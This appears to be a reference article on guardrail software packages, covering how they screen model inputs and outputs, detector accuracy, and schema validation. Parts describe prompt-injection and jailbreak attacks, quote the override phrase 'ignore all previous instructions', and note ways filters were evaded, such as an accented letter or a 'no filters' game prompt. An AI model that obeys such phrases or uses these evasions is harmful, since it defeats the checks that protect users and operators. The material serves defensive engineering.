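# Guardrail software packages and the safety research they carry into applications

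## What is a guardrail framework, and what does it do to a request?

A guardrail framework is a software package that checks the inputs and outputs of a language model in an application. A company building a support chatbot or a document search tool often rents the model from a provider and cannot retrain it, but it can put its own code between the user and the model. A guardrail framework supplies much of that code. It provides ready-made checks and lets the company set their order and what happens when one fails. Three open-source Python packages from 2023 represent three different designs: NeMo Guardrails from the chip maker NVIDIA, Guardrails AI from a start-up of the same name, and LLM Guard from a start-up called Laiyer AI. A check is called a rail in NeMo Guardrails, a validator in Guardrails AI, and a scanner in LLM Guard.

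Model providers train their models to refuse some requests. In *NeMo Guardrails*, the paper that introduced NVIDIA's package, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) call the result "embedded" rails and contrast them with "programmable" rails, which a developer can write, read and change without changing the model. They recommend using both, and not relying on the package alone where safety is at stake.

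### One question on its way through

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that answers customers' questions using the shop's policy documents. A customer writes that his name is John Doe, gives his e-mail address, and asks whether he can still return a broken kettle after 40 days.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* puts input checks first. They run before the model receives anything, and each can let the message through, change it or reject it. A check for PII (personally identifiable information, such as names, addresses and account numbers) would change this message. Guardrails AI's *Use on fail actions* contains an almost identical case, in which a validator called DetectPII replaces John Doe's name and e-mail address in a sentence with the labels PERSON and EMAIL_ADDRESS. Langfuse's *Security and guardrails* demonstrates a pair of LLM Guard scanners for the job. Anonymize removes the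 personal details from the input, a "vault" keeps them, and Deanonymize restores them in the answer.

Another input check looks for attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its makers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that tries to replace the developer's instructions with its own, such as a message telling the shop's assistant to forget its rules and approve every refund. Protect AI (2024), the security company that bought LLM Guard, separates direct injections, which arrive in the user's message, from indirect ones, which sit in data that the model reads later. People who build these packages do not always distinguish jailbreaks from injections. Rebedea and colleagues use the terms as synonyms, and a check named after one often covers both.

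The application now searches its policy documents for passages on returns that the model can use in its answer. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* shows that checks at this stage can drop a passage or mask parts of it before it enters the prompt. These checks are the last chance to stop an indirect injection before the model reads it. The risk is small for policy pages that the shop wrote itself, but it grows once the assistant also searches customer reviews or the open web. If the assistant can look up John Doe's order in a database, further checks, which NVIDIA calls execution rails, examine the lookup's inputs and results.

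Then the model writes its draft. Suppose the draft gives the customer 60 days, but the retrieved policy allows 30. One type of output check, a grounding check, tests whether the retrieved documents support the answer, so it can catch this error. Other output checks look for harmful content, leaked personal data or a broken format.

What follows a failed check is up to the developer, and Guardrails AI has the fullest menu. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* lists the actions:

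- record the failure in the log and return the text anyway;
- raise an exception, which hands the problem to the application's own code;
- withhold the answer;
- rewrite it by a fixed procedure, for example by deleting the sentences that a validator takes for hallucinations;
- re-ask, which means sending the failed output back to the model with the error and requesting a corrected one;
- rewrite first, check again, and re-ask only if the new version fails too;
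- drop only the offending field, where the output is structured data.

The kettle answer could reach the customer unchanged with a note in the log, have its wrong sentence removed, or go back to the model for a second try. Only logging and exceptions work with streaming, where the customer sees the answer appear word by word. The other actions need the text before anyone reads it, so the customer waits longer. Guardrails AI recommends exceptions once an application becomes complex, because the developer's code can then respond differently to different failures.

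NeMo Guardrails typically answers a blocked message with a safe reply that the developer wrote in advance. LLM Guard leaves more to the application. According to VIPS's *LLM Guard*, its main function for prompts returns a cleaned text, a verdict and a score, which the application can then handle as its developer chooses. Developers can also have it stop at the first failed scan, which saves the time and cost of running the rest, according to Protect AI's *LLM Security without compromising cost, speed, and accuracy*.

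### Three designs

NVIDIA distributes NeMo Guardrails under the Apache 2.0 licence. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the package's repository to 18 April 2023. In the launch announcement, *Right on Track*, Cohen listed topic control alongside safety and security, giving the example that a customer-service assistant should not answer questions about the weather.

Colang, a small language for writing conversations as flows, sets this package apart. The developer gives a few sample messages, attaches a label to them, and writes down what the bot should do next. NVIDIA's example for insults has one sample message ("You are stupid"), the label "express insult", and a flow in which the bot calmly offers its help. Few customers will type exactly those words, so the package needs a way to label any message. Rebedea and colleagues describe three steps. First, the software finds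 the stored samples most similar to the new message (five of them, in the published version), puts them into a prompt, and has the language model write a label, which the researchers call a canonical form. Second, the software takes the bot's next action from the flow that matches the label, or has the model propose one if no flow matches. Third, the model writes the reply for that action.

By the paper's estimate, three model calls in a row take about three times as long and cost about three times as much as one. The scheme also performed well only with at least three samples per label. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), an academic review, gives this dependence on samples as its main reservation and ties the package's effectiveness closely to the nearest-neighbour search that picks them.

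The safety rails of 2023 were simpler. For moderation and fact-checking, the package sent the text to a language model with a yes-or-no question. A language model prompted to give a verdict on a text is called an LLM judge. Rebedea and colleagues offered their sample applications as demonstrations and told developers to strengthen them before use. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* for the package now lists the company's own safety models, community models and outside services in addition to the prompts.

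Guardrails AI designed its library around individual checks, called validators. GeekWire's *Guardrails AI, a startup co-founded by Seattle tech vet Diego Oppenheimer* reported that Shreya Rajpal, who had worked on self-driving cars and at Apple, founded the company with Oppenheimer in 2023. The company released the library as open source the same year. A developer creates a Guard object and adds validators to it, each with its own settings and its own action on failure. The validators come from Guardrails Hub, an online collection that Rajpal announced on 15 February 2024 in Guardrails AI's *The Future of AI Reliability Is Open and Collaborative* (2024). Outsiders can contribute to the collection. Validators can be simple rules or more advanced AI checks, according to the company's press release, carried by TMCnet (2024).

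The library also helps developers get answers in a set structure, which has little to do with attacks. A developer declares the fields an answer must contain, such as a pet's species and name, and the library gets the model to fill them in. According to Guardrails AI's February 2025 documentation, the library uses the model's function-calling feature if it has one and otherwise writes the required format into the prompt. Stanciuc (2026), in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*, reported in September that Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, had acquired Guardrails AI.

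LLM Guard has the simplest design of the three. The developer makes one list of scanners for prompts and another for outputs, and the package runs the text through them. It has no language for dialogue. Neal Swaelens and Oleksandr Yaremchuk founded Laiyer AI, the company behind it. According to Ecosyste.ms, the repository dates from 27 July 2023 and carries the permissive MIT licence. Protect AI announced its purchase of Laiyer AI on 31 January 2024. Cankurt, in *LLM Guard*, counts 15 input and 20 output scanners. The package is no longer maintained, and its repository has been read-only since July 2026.

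### Where the checks run

In the simplest arrangement, a framework is a library that the developer installs in the application, which then calls the framework where it used to call the model. All three packages can work this way or run as a separate server, which lets several applications share one set of checks and means they don't have to be written in Python. Red Hat supports NeMo Guardrails as part of its own platform, and its *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes two addresses on such a server. One only checks a text and returns the verdict. The other checks the input, calls the model, checks the output and returns the answer. NVIDIA also promotes a container version to large operators. According to its *Overview*, this version uses the same configuration files as the library.

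A model gateway moves the checks further from the application. It is a program that routes an organisation's calls to language models from any provider, so an administrator can impose a check on every team at once. LiteLLM, a widely integrated gateway, lists about fifty guardrail options in its documentation. They include Guardrails AI, Presidio (Microsoft's tool for finding personal data) and an LLM judge. Many of the others are commercial services that receive the text and return a verdict. The list uses the word "guardrail" loosely, since one entry compresses long documents to reduce the number of input tokens. LiteLLM's *Prompt Security* shows settings for running a check before, during or after the model call. By default any failed check blocks the request, but LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* lets an administrator chain checks so that text that fails a fast filter goes on to a stricter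 one.

Developers can also use the same validators to evaluate stored answers, when there is nothing to block. MLflow, a platform for tracking and evaluating machine-learning systems, can apply them as scorers to a collection of stored questions and answers. Each answer gets a yes or no for properties such as toxicity and personal data, and the developer reads the results afterwards. Databricks' *Guardrails AI scorers*, updated in March 2026, calls this "rule-based" evaluation, although several of the scorers take a numerical threshold, which a plain rule would not need.

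Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail package lets developers run many safety models with the same command and switch between them by changing a name. *Introducing any-guardrail* divides the models into LLM judges and small classifiers, which read a text and return a label. It explains that each model has its own way of preparing text and reading results.

One of these forms can also call another. NeMo Guardrails can call validators from Guardrails Hub to find personal data, and a gateway can call Guardrails AI. As a result, a developer who turns on a check in one product may be running a detector that somebody else built for another.

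### Detectors, thresholds and errors

A check's detector is the rule, trained model or prompt that produces a score or verdict. If it produces a score, the developer or the package's maintainers set a threshold, the score at which the check changes its verdict, for example from allow to block.

Every detector makes two kinds of mistake, and a small calculation shows how they relate. Rebedea and colleagues tested their moderation rails with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts. With input and output rails both active, the system blocked close to 99% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the helpful ones. Applied to 100 attacks and 900 harmless prompts, those rates give:

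| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Recall is the share of true cases that a check flags, here 99 of 100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the check flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 99 of 117, or about 85%.

Precision depends on how common attacks are, as well as on the detector's recall and false positive rate for a given kind of text. If the shop's assistant receives 100 attacks among 100,000 messages, the same detector flags 99 attacks and 1,998 harmless messages. Precision falls below 5%, which means about 20 of every 21 blocked customers did nothing wrong.

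The 99% is the recall of the model and the rails together. Without rails, the model already turned away 93% of the harmful prompts, so the rails added about six percentage points. The test prompts were also easier to tell apart than a disguised attack and an odd but innocent question, because the harmful ones had the highest harm scores in their collection and the helpful ones came from a separate collection of ordinary requests.

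Each threshold setting gives a recall and a false positive rate, and this pair is called an operating point. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. The yes/no judge in this test has no adjustable threshold. Its developer can reword the question or change the model, but can't make small, controlled reductions in false alarms.

A guardrail's results depend heavily on its detector, as Rob Geada showed in a tutorial for Red Hat in September 2026. He built a check against prompt injection three times in NeMo Guardrails. The first version looked for one phrase, "ignore all previous instructions", and adding an accent to a single letter got past it. The second used 35 text patterns that he wrote. They stopped three obvious attacks, missed all four rephrased ones, and blocked four harmless questions, including one about entering recovery mode on a laptop.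 The third used a classifier that Protect AI had trained on injection attacks, with a threshold of 0.5. It judged 12 of 13 prompts correctly, missing only an invitation to play a game in which the AI has no filters. Thirteen prompts, several of them chosen to defeat the patterns, cannot establish an error rate for either detector, but they do show that two checks with the same purpose, in the same package, can fail on quite different texts.

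Geada's configuration files name the kind of detector, but most labels in these packages name only the danger. Under jailbreak protection, NVIDIA's overview lists a prompt to a language model, a set of heuristics, a trained model and several outside services. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* uses as its example a "toxic language" validator that looks only for two swear words in lowercase. Examples of correct behaviour don't show how a check works either. In Guardrails AI's introductory demonstration, a check for competitors' names passes "An apple a day" and stops a sentence about Apple's new iPhone. A model that can tell the fruit from the company would produce these results, but so would a case-sensitive text search for "Apple".

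A check may use a method from a published paper, a trained model, a prompt or a rule, and its name does not indicate which. How much research on jailbreaks, hallucination and data leakage reaches applications through these packages depends on what the checks contain and how much of each method the packages keep.

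## What do the catalogues contain: research methods, trained models, prompts or rules?

Most detectors in the three catalogues are rules, trained models or prompts. A rule is a test that a programmer can write out in full, such as a search for a word, a limit on length, or an attempt to read a text as JSON (a common format for structured data). Trained models learn from examples, and include classifiers, models for named-entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organisations in a text), and embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meaning. A prompt-based detector, or LLM judge, needs only a prompt and access to a language model.

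A method from a research paper can take any of these forms, so research methods have a separate count that overlaps with the others. A check qualifies if its name or description identifies a method or safety model that has its own research paper. A check doesn't qualify just because it builds on a general-purpose language model such as BERT, since so many text classifiers are built that way.

### The Guardrails Hub

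Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* listed 65 validators on 24 November 2026, each with a one-line description and some with the tag "ML", "LLM" or "Rule". In July, PyPI, the public index developers use to install Python packages, had a separate package for each of the same 65. The counts in the table are this reference's own, based on the validators' names, descriptions and tags, plus the installation notes for one validator.

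| Detector | Validators | Tagged ML | Tagged LLM | Tagged Rule | No tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, string test or format test | 27 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| Trained model | 19 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Prompt to an LLM judge | 11 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Not clear | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 65 | 21 | 8 | 1 | 35 |

Three of the 19 trained models are also published methods: Llama Guard from Meta, ShieldGemma from Google, and GLiNER, a name-finding model that one of the personal-data validators uses. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that take a written policy as input, but they count as trained models because Meta and Google trained them specifically to judge whether content is harmful. Three is a minimum, because a validator with a generic name may contain a published method that its description doesn't mention.

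Rules are the largest group. They include Two Words, Uppercase and Valid JSON, as well as several security checks. Secrets Present looks for patterns typical of passwords and access keys, and Detect System Prompt Leakage compares an answer with the developer's hidden instructions by fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences between strings. Valid Address and Endpoint Is Reachable query an outside service, but they count as rules because they look something up without interpreting any text.

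Of the eight unclear cases, Quotes Price, Mentions Drugs and Internal Domains are probably simple searches, which would bring the number of rules to 30. The other five, including Restrict To Topic and Wiki Provenance, probably use a model.

Only four of the 65 validators are meant to detect jailbreaks or prompt injection. Detect Jailbreak is tagged ML, Detect Prompt Injection relies on an outside library called Rebuff, and Prompt Injection Detector and Unusual Prompt both work by prompting a language model.

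The tags cannot replace this kind of sorting. Guardrails AI lists them under a filter called "Infrastructure Requirements", so they may describe what a validator needs to run rather than how it performs its check. They are unreliable on either reading. The ML tag is applied to Ban List, whose description mentions fuzzy search; Redundant Sentences, which uses fuzzy matching; and Cucumber Expression Match, which compares a text with a pattern that the developer writes. Two more validators with the ML tag, Provenance LLM and Logic Check, are prompts to a language model. The first has "LLM" in its name, and the second needs an OpenAI key and an OpenAI model, according to Guardrails AI's installation notes. An older Guardrails AI page listed Logic Check's type as "Format".

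Conversely, the ML tag is wrongly missing from Bert Toxic Language Validator, Provenance NLI and Presidio Gliner PII, each of which has a trained model in its name or description.

This makes the figure of 19 trained models less certain. For 12 of them, the ML tag is the only evidence of how they work. In nine other cases, the tag can be checked against a name, a description or installation notes, and it is wrong in five. The tag is probably right more often among the 12, because they include Toxic Language and NSFW Text, whose jobs are hard to do well with rules, but the true number could still be a few lower than 19. The descriptions also contain mistakes. Responsiveness Check has the same description as Politeness Check, which is about ensuring that the output is polite.

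### LLM Guard and NeMo Guardrails

LLM Guard appears to have 21 output scanners, one more than the usual figure of 20. Cankurt's list leaves out BanCode, which blocks answers containing program code. A 2024 copy of the package's introduction at Ecosyste.ms includes BanCode among 21 output scanners, and Protect AI's *Ban Code Scanner* documents it. The 15 input scanners bring the total to 36. Ten scanners appear in both the input and output lists, so the package has 26 different ones.

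Using the same criteria, and again as this reference's own count, the scanners divide as follows:

| Detector | Input scanners | Output scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, string test or format test | 5 | 6 |
| Trained model | 6 | 9 |
| Prompt to an LLM judge | 0 | 0 |
| Not clear | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 21 |

The evidence comes from Protect AI's changelog and documentation, Cankurt's descriptions and, for the toxicity, bias, gibberish and secrets scanners, DEV.co's profile of the package. The scanners whose method is unclear include some that identify a text's language or find competitors' names. Developers commonly use trained models for these tasks, so the count of 15 scanners with trained models is probably too low. No description mentions prompting a language model, and Cankurt notes that all processing runs locally.

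LLM Guard therefore relies on trained models more than the Guardrails Hub does, but no scanner's name or description identifies a published method. According to Protect AI's changelog, the package's makers switched the prompt-injection scanner to their own model in November 2023. Some of the other models were general-purpose, and several scanners could share one, so a package can have fewer distinct detectors than scanners. A copy of the changelog at Safety CLI records a release in which three scanners used the same text classifier: BanTopics, which blocks chosen subjects, FactualConsistency, which compares an answer with its context, and NoRefusal, which detects when the language model declines to answer.

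NVIDIA's catalogue for NeMo Guardrails is hard to count this way because its eight groups can overlap. Six are named after a danger or a task: content safety, jailbreak protection, topic control, personal data, the security of agents (models that use tools), and fact-checking. The other two are named after a type of detector: self-checks, in which a language model judges inputs, outputs or facts, and services from other companies. A jailbreak check that uses an outside service could therefore belong to two groups.

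The outside services need their own category, alongside trained models and prompts, because a developer who sends text to another company's server usually cannot see whether a rule or a model produced the result. Trained models and prompts are more prominent in NVIDIA's catalogue than in the Guardrails Hub, and NVIDIA has no group for format checks. However, its heuristics for jailbreaks are rules.

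### What a count leaves out

Each entry in these tables counts equally, however many applications use it. Sky Validator, which looks for negative statements about a single company called Sky Electric, counts as much as Llama Guard. An application might install only one of the 65 validators, such as one for personal data. Rules will also tend to be over-represented in any open collection because they are quick to write. A contributor can produce a check for uppercase letters in a few minutes, while a classifier needs training data and computing time.

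The figures also don't measure quality. A rule that checks whether a number is between 1 and 10 can be right every time, while a trained jailbreak detector may miss half the attacks. Finally, the count of published methods depends on what maintainers choose to mention. They can use a paper without naming it, or name one and use little of its method.

### Seven papers in one package

Aigis is a small open-source package for securing AI agents. The documentation of Aigis 1.0.1 (2026) prominently advertises seven published papers in one package with no dependencies beyond Python. Few people used it at first. Ecosyste.ms recorded 15 GitHub stars two days after version 1.0 appeared on 7 May 2026, and pepy.tech's *pyaigis* page later showed 22,508 total downloads, 1,235 of them in the latest 30 days. Aigis is therefore weak evidence of what most developers run, but its documentation lists the modules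 that represent each paper, so readers can compare them with the originals.

One of the seven is *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), a defence against prompt injection. Applications usually paste the developer's instruction and the outside data into one text, where the model cannot tell them apart. StruQ combines a front end with a language model trained to follow only the instruction part. The front end places reserved markers between the instruction and the data, and repeatedly deletes copies of those markers from the data until none remain, so that an attacker cannot forge a boundary. To train the model, the researchers left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, they added an extra instruction to every example that included outside data, and the correct answer ignored it.

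The researchers tested this on two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. On Llama, attacks that told the model to ignore its previous instructions succeeded 12% of the time without the defence and never with it. The success rate of a stronger attack, which faked a finished answer using the real markers, fell from 96% to 0%. The defence was less effective against attacks that a program had optimised for each prompt. The strongest of these still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

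In Aigis, the StructuredMessage component divides a prompt into slots for system text, instruction and data. It raises an error if the data slot contains role markers or phrases typical of attempts to override instructions. The separate slots and the ban on forged markers come recognisably from StruQ. Aigis doesn't include StruQ's trained model, and the phrase check replaces only part of what that model does.

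The filter that Chen and colleagues built protected the boundary by removing the real markers, not by looking for suspicious wording, and the trained model handled whatever got through. Their own attacks on the system show how much depended on the model. When they used markers slightly different from the real ones, which the filter does not remove, the attacks succeeded in up to 96% of cases against an ordinary model and in at most 1% against the trained one. Aigis doesn't supply this training, but an application that uses it may still get some of the protection from its model provider, since OpenAI has trained at least one model with a related method.

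Aigis departs in a different way from a second paper, *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026), which describes how to assemble training data for a prompt-injection classifier. Corll sorted examples into cells by type of attack and language, then matched the attacks in each cell with harmless texts of similar topic, format and length. A classifier trained on these pairs cannot succeed by learning that attacks tend to be long or contain the word "password". The classifier is a linear support vector machine, a simple model that adds up learned weights for short sequences of characters.

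In one experiment, Corll kept the type of classifier fixed and varied the share of matched data. The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, rose from 0.788 with no matched data to 0.837 with only matched data.

Aigis represents Corll's paper with a fast first screen that scores a text by how likely its three-character sequences are. Corll's classifier used sequences of three to five characters and learned a weight for each. Both analyze characters, run quickly and sit at the front of the pipeline. The Aigis documentation does not mention matched training data, the paper's main contribution, so Corll's test results may not hold for the Aigis screen.

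Aigis makes the same substitution in its filter for retrieved documents. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) presents a model, trained on simulated attacks, that reads the user's request alongside the data and removes malicious instructions while keeping the useful content. Aigis also removes suspicious sentences, or drops the whole passage, before the text reaches the language model. It finds them with its existing patterns and similarity scores and, as described, does not use the user's request to decide what to remove.

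AdvJudge-Zero demonstrated attacks on LLM judges, and the maintainer of Aigis wrote 15 rule patterns in English and Japanese to match those attacks.

Later versions describe the link to research differently. Aigis 1.1.0, released on 15 May 2026, described each listed detector as the implementation of a named result, but added that the papers show where a failure was first documented. The documentation of Aigis 2.0.1, from August, describes the detectors as "grounded in" named results and refers to more than 260 patterns drawn from papers. "Grounded in" describes the modules better than "implementation", at least for the four papers above.

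According to the package's own test, version 1.1.0 caught 144 of 154 attacks and raised no false alarms on 26 harmless inputs. The maintainer chose the examples, and 26 harmless inputs are few enough that a check that wrongly flagged one harmless message in ten would still pass all of them about once in 15 attempts.

### The engineering case for rules

The maintainer of Aigis deliberately left out trained detectors. There are good engineering reasons to do so, and speed is the easiest to measure. Corll timed the linear classifier at under a millisecond per text. On the same machine, Prompt Guard 2, a small trained model from Meta, took a median of 49 milliseconds, and one text in 20 took 324 milliseconds or longer. Five such checks run in sequence would add about a quarter of a second to a typical request. An LLM judge adds another model call, which the developer may also have to pay for.

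Rules also produce the same verdict for the same input every time, so a developer can write a test once and run it after every change to the application. If an outside company hosts the judge, its verdicts can change when that company updates its model.

Debugging is simpler too. When Aigis blocks a message, it returns the names of the rules that matched, such as "Ignore Previous Instructions". The developer can find the rule, see which words triggered it and change it. A score of 0.93 from a neural network doesn't give the developer a comparable place to start. Security departments may care about this as much as programmers do. Aigis is now marketed mainly to companies whose security staff must approve an AI agent before anyone may use it, and for them readable rules and a log of every decision are part of the product.

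Corll adds that LLM judges have a security weakness. Because they follow instructions, an attacker can try to get a favourable verdict by putting instructions in the text being judged. A string search doesn't follow instructions, so attackers must instead avoid the wording it matches, which can be very easy, as Geada's accented letter showed.

Rules are the right tool for some jobs. A parser can establish whether a text is valid JSON, and using a trained model instead would only make the answer less certain. Rules work less well when the meaning of a text matters. By its own account, Aigis will miss attacks that can only be detected with a deep understanding of language. Its rules for agents list forbidden actions, so an action that no rule covers goes ahead unless the developer reverses the default.

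Most of these advantages do not require handwritten rules. Corll's linear classifier learned its weights from data, yet it is fast, gives the same answer every time, and lets a developer look up which character sequences raised the score. It caught 95.97% of the attacks in a test set of 524 cases, against 44.35% for Prompt Guard 2. Corll used the same definition of an attack for the test set and the training data, which favours Corll's classifier. The gap in recall is therefore less trustworthy than the gap in speed.

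Corll proposes the classifier as one part of a defence. The fast classifier screens every request, and slower checks that consider context handle the cases it cannot settle. The classifier struggles with messages that quote an attack to discuss it, such as a question from a computer security student.

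## How much of the use is checking the format of outputs?

Format checking may be the main reason developers install Guardrails AI, but public evidence can't confirm it. The company designed the library around structured output, and outside tutorials often teach it for that purpose, but download counts and GitHub stars don't show which checks people run. If they mostly run format checks, less safety research reaches applications through the library, because those checks come from ordinary data validation in programming and owe almost nothing to work on jailbreaks, hallucination or data leakage.

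### From schema to re-ask

A schema lists the fields a program expects in its data, the type of each field, and any limits on the values. Guardrails AI's original format for schemas was RAIL, an XML-based markup language that holds the prompt and the output format in one specification. In a January 2024 tutorial, the company still placed RAIL "at the heart of Guardrails". By then developers could also write the specification with Pydantic, a Python library for declaring data types and checking data against them. The company's 2026 introduction uses Pydantic.

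The tutorial extracts a list of fees from a document. Each fee's name must be in lower case and two words long, and each rule has its own setting for what the package does when a name breaks it. If the model writes "Annual Membership Fee", the package can change the capitals itself, but it has to prompt the model again to fix the length.

A longer example in Guardrails AI's *Generate structured data*, as it stood in July 2026, turns a courier company's chat messages into a delivery schedule. A Pydantic class lists the customer's name, the times and places of pick-up and drop-off, and the price as text with a currency symbol. One customer, Nelson and Murdock, accepts a quote of $23. Suppose the model returns this record:

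```json
{
  "customer_name": "Nelson and Murdock",
  "pickup_time": "June 3, 10:00am",
  "pickup_location": "797 9th Avenue",
  "dropoff_time": "June 3, 10:30am",
  "dropoff_location": "61 Center Street"
  "price": 23
}
```

The package first has to parse the text, or turn it into data a program can use. Parsing fails because there is no comma before "price". If the developer has chosen re-ask, the package asks the model again, and the model adds the comma. The text now parses, but the price is a number where the schema requires text. After another re-ask, the model writes "$23.00", and only the check on the customer's name remains.

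The check on the customer's name requires two words, each beginning with a capital letter. "Nelson and Murdock" fails because it has three words, although it is the customer's real name. If asked again, the model might well write "Nelson Murdock", which would pass and leave a valid record with the wrong name. The faulty record is invented, but the pattern comes from Guardrails AI's own example, where it would reject at least two of the three customers' names in the chat even if the model copied them exactly.

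### The arithmetic of re-asking

In theory, re-asking adds few calls. Suppose 90% of a model's outputs are valid, each attempt is independent of the others, and the software re-asks at most twice. All three attempts fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases, so 99.9% of requests end with a valid record. One request in ten needs a second call and one in a hundred needs a third, so the average is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11 calls per request.

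Independence is a poor assumption because each re-ask goes to the same model with the same schema and source text, so whatever caused the first failure is often still there. Suppose instead that 5% of requests can never succeed, perhaps because a field is too short for what it has to hold, and that each attempt at the other 95% succeeds 94.7% of the time. The first call still produces 90% valid records. Allowing up to two re-asks raises the total to only 95%, with an average of 1.15 calls per request, and further re-asks would add almost nothing.

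How often a model's first attempt is valid varies widely with the model and the schema. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that 8% of GPT-4o's outputs did not parse and 13% broke the schema. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 5,000 extraction tasks based on written text. GPT-5.4 returned a valid record in 99.97% of them, and the median model in 97.5%. The two tests used different schemas, so the gap between their results doesn't measure progress precisely.

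In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) studied a complete re-ask loop in August 2026, using Pydantic without Guardrails AI. Nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions in three steps. Each step's prompt included its own schema, and after a failure the program retried up to three times with the error attached. Of 2,896 first attempts, 75.7% were valid. More than two thirds of the failures came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed all 475 of its first attempts. The other eight models succeeded in 90.5% of theirs.

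Haiku had wrapped every record in a Markdown code fence, the three backticks that mark program code in a chat. After it received the error message, 240 of its 475 second attempts were valid, and 451 steps eventually succeeded. One failure in a re-ask loop can therefore also make the next less likely, because the model can use the error message to correct its output.

The remaining 24 steps used up all their retries. In each, the same field was over its length limit on all four attempts. The error messages were part of the problem, because while the record was inside a fence, the only error reported was that the text did not parse. In 23 of the 24 steps, the model therefore received the length error only once, before its final attempt. Verma recommends removing the fence before checking, so that the first message can include the length error, but has not tested whether this reduces failures.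 *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), a small study of how models correct failed work, provides some support. With raw error output, success was no higher after eight model calls than after four. With feedback that gave the location of the fault and the expected value, one of the models continued to improve up to six calls.

Sometimes the schema causes the failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke length limits 18 times in Verma's tests, mostly by a small margin, such as 251 to 315 characters in a field limited to 250. When Verma checked the same stored outputs against looser limits, all 18 passed, and the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. Patterns can cause the same problem. One of the GPT-5.6 models gave an entity named after a street address the identifier "888_7th_avenue", which failed because identifiers had to begin with a letter. If nothing later in the program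 needs such a limit, the developer pays for unnecessary re-asks.

### Constrained decoding and provider modes

Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The decoding software blocks the tokens that could not lead to a valid output. In the courier record, it would block the start of the "price" field until the model had written a comma.

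Outlines, an open-source library, blocks tokens that would break the schema by first converting the schema into a regular expression, a formal pattern for text. Guardrails AI offers a formatter called JSONFormer, which the Guardrails AI guide compares to a fill-in-the-blanks game. JSONFormer works only with models that run through Hugging Face's software, because blocking tokens requires access to the model's probabilities.

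Developers who rent a model are limited to the options its provider offers, and Guardrails AI covers three of them. JSON mode ensures that the output is valid JSON but not that it has the right fields, so the guide also puts the schema in the prompt. With function calling, the model fills in the inputs of a function, which match the schema. Strict JSON mode sends the schema to the provider, which enforces it during generation. With all three, Guardrails AI translates the Pydantic class into a form the provider accepts and checks the result.

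Enforcement works only for schemas that the software supports. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six enforcement tools on almost 10,000 real schemas. Without enforcement, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters produced valid records for 90% of the function-call schemas but only 13% of the hard ones from GitHub. OpenAI's service accepted 89% of the function-call schemas and 9% of the hard ones. When it accepted a schema, the output complied at least 92% of the time. Outlines succeeded on 95% of the function-call schemas but only 3% of the hard ones, mostly because it exceeded the researchers' 40-second time limits. The benchmark comes from the makers of Guidance, a competing library that did best in most of the comparisons. All these products have had well over a year to improve since then.

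Newer tests also show that provider enforcement can fall short. In Singh and colleagues' test on 115 meeting transcripts, enforcement raised the share of valid records from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered it from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. Length could be one cause, since a record cut off at the researchers' 2,048-token limit is invalid in any mode.

Developers therefore still have reason to validate the output afterwards. Verma adds that some Pydantic rules, such as a rule that two fields must agree, have no equivalent in a JSON schema. In the courier example, checking that the drop-off comes after the pick-up would take a few lines of ordinary code.

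### Does a required format make answers worse?

Requiring a format can make a model's answers less accurate, and asking for the format seems to do more damage than enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form answers with answers in JSON and three other formats. For six models with openly available weights, a prompt that asked for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Blocking invalid tokens lowered it by another 1.6 points. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format.

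*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports that one of those three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, fell from 88.7% to 52.5% accuracy on hard competition mathematics when it had to answer in JSON. Lee and colleagues had found a slight gain on a similar set of problems. Answer length probably explains much of the disagreement. Fan's schema required the model to write out its understanding of the problem, its approach and a check of every step, and many of Haiku's answers hit the token limit before they were complete. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy with the same schema. The stronger Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder set, but the difference was only seven problems out of 133.

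Fan also compared different ways of getting structured output from GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old OpenAI model:

| Form of the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Free text with reasoning | 60% |
| Provider's JSON mode, no schema | 51% |
| Long JSON schema in the prompt | 34% |
| Forced function call | 10% |

The gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. The forced function call did so badly because the model sent only the values for the function and no working. Guardrails AI's example for function calling also forces the call. Copying an address out of a chat takes much less working than solving a mathematics problem, so forcing the call would probably do far less harm to a courier schedule.

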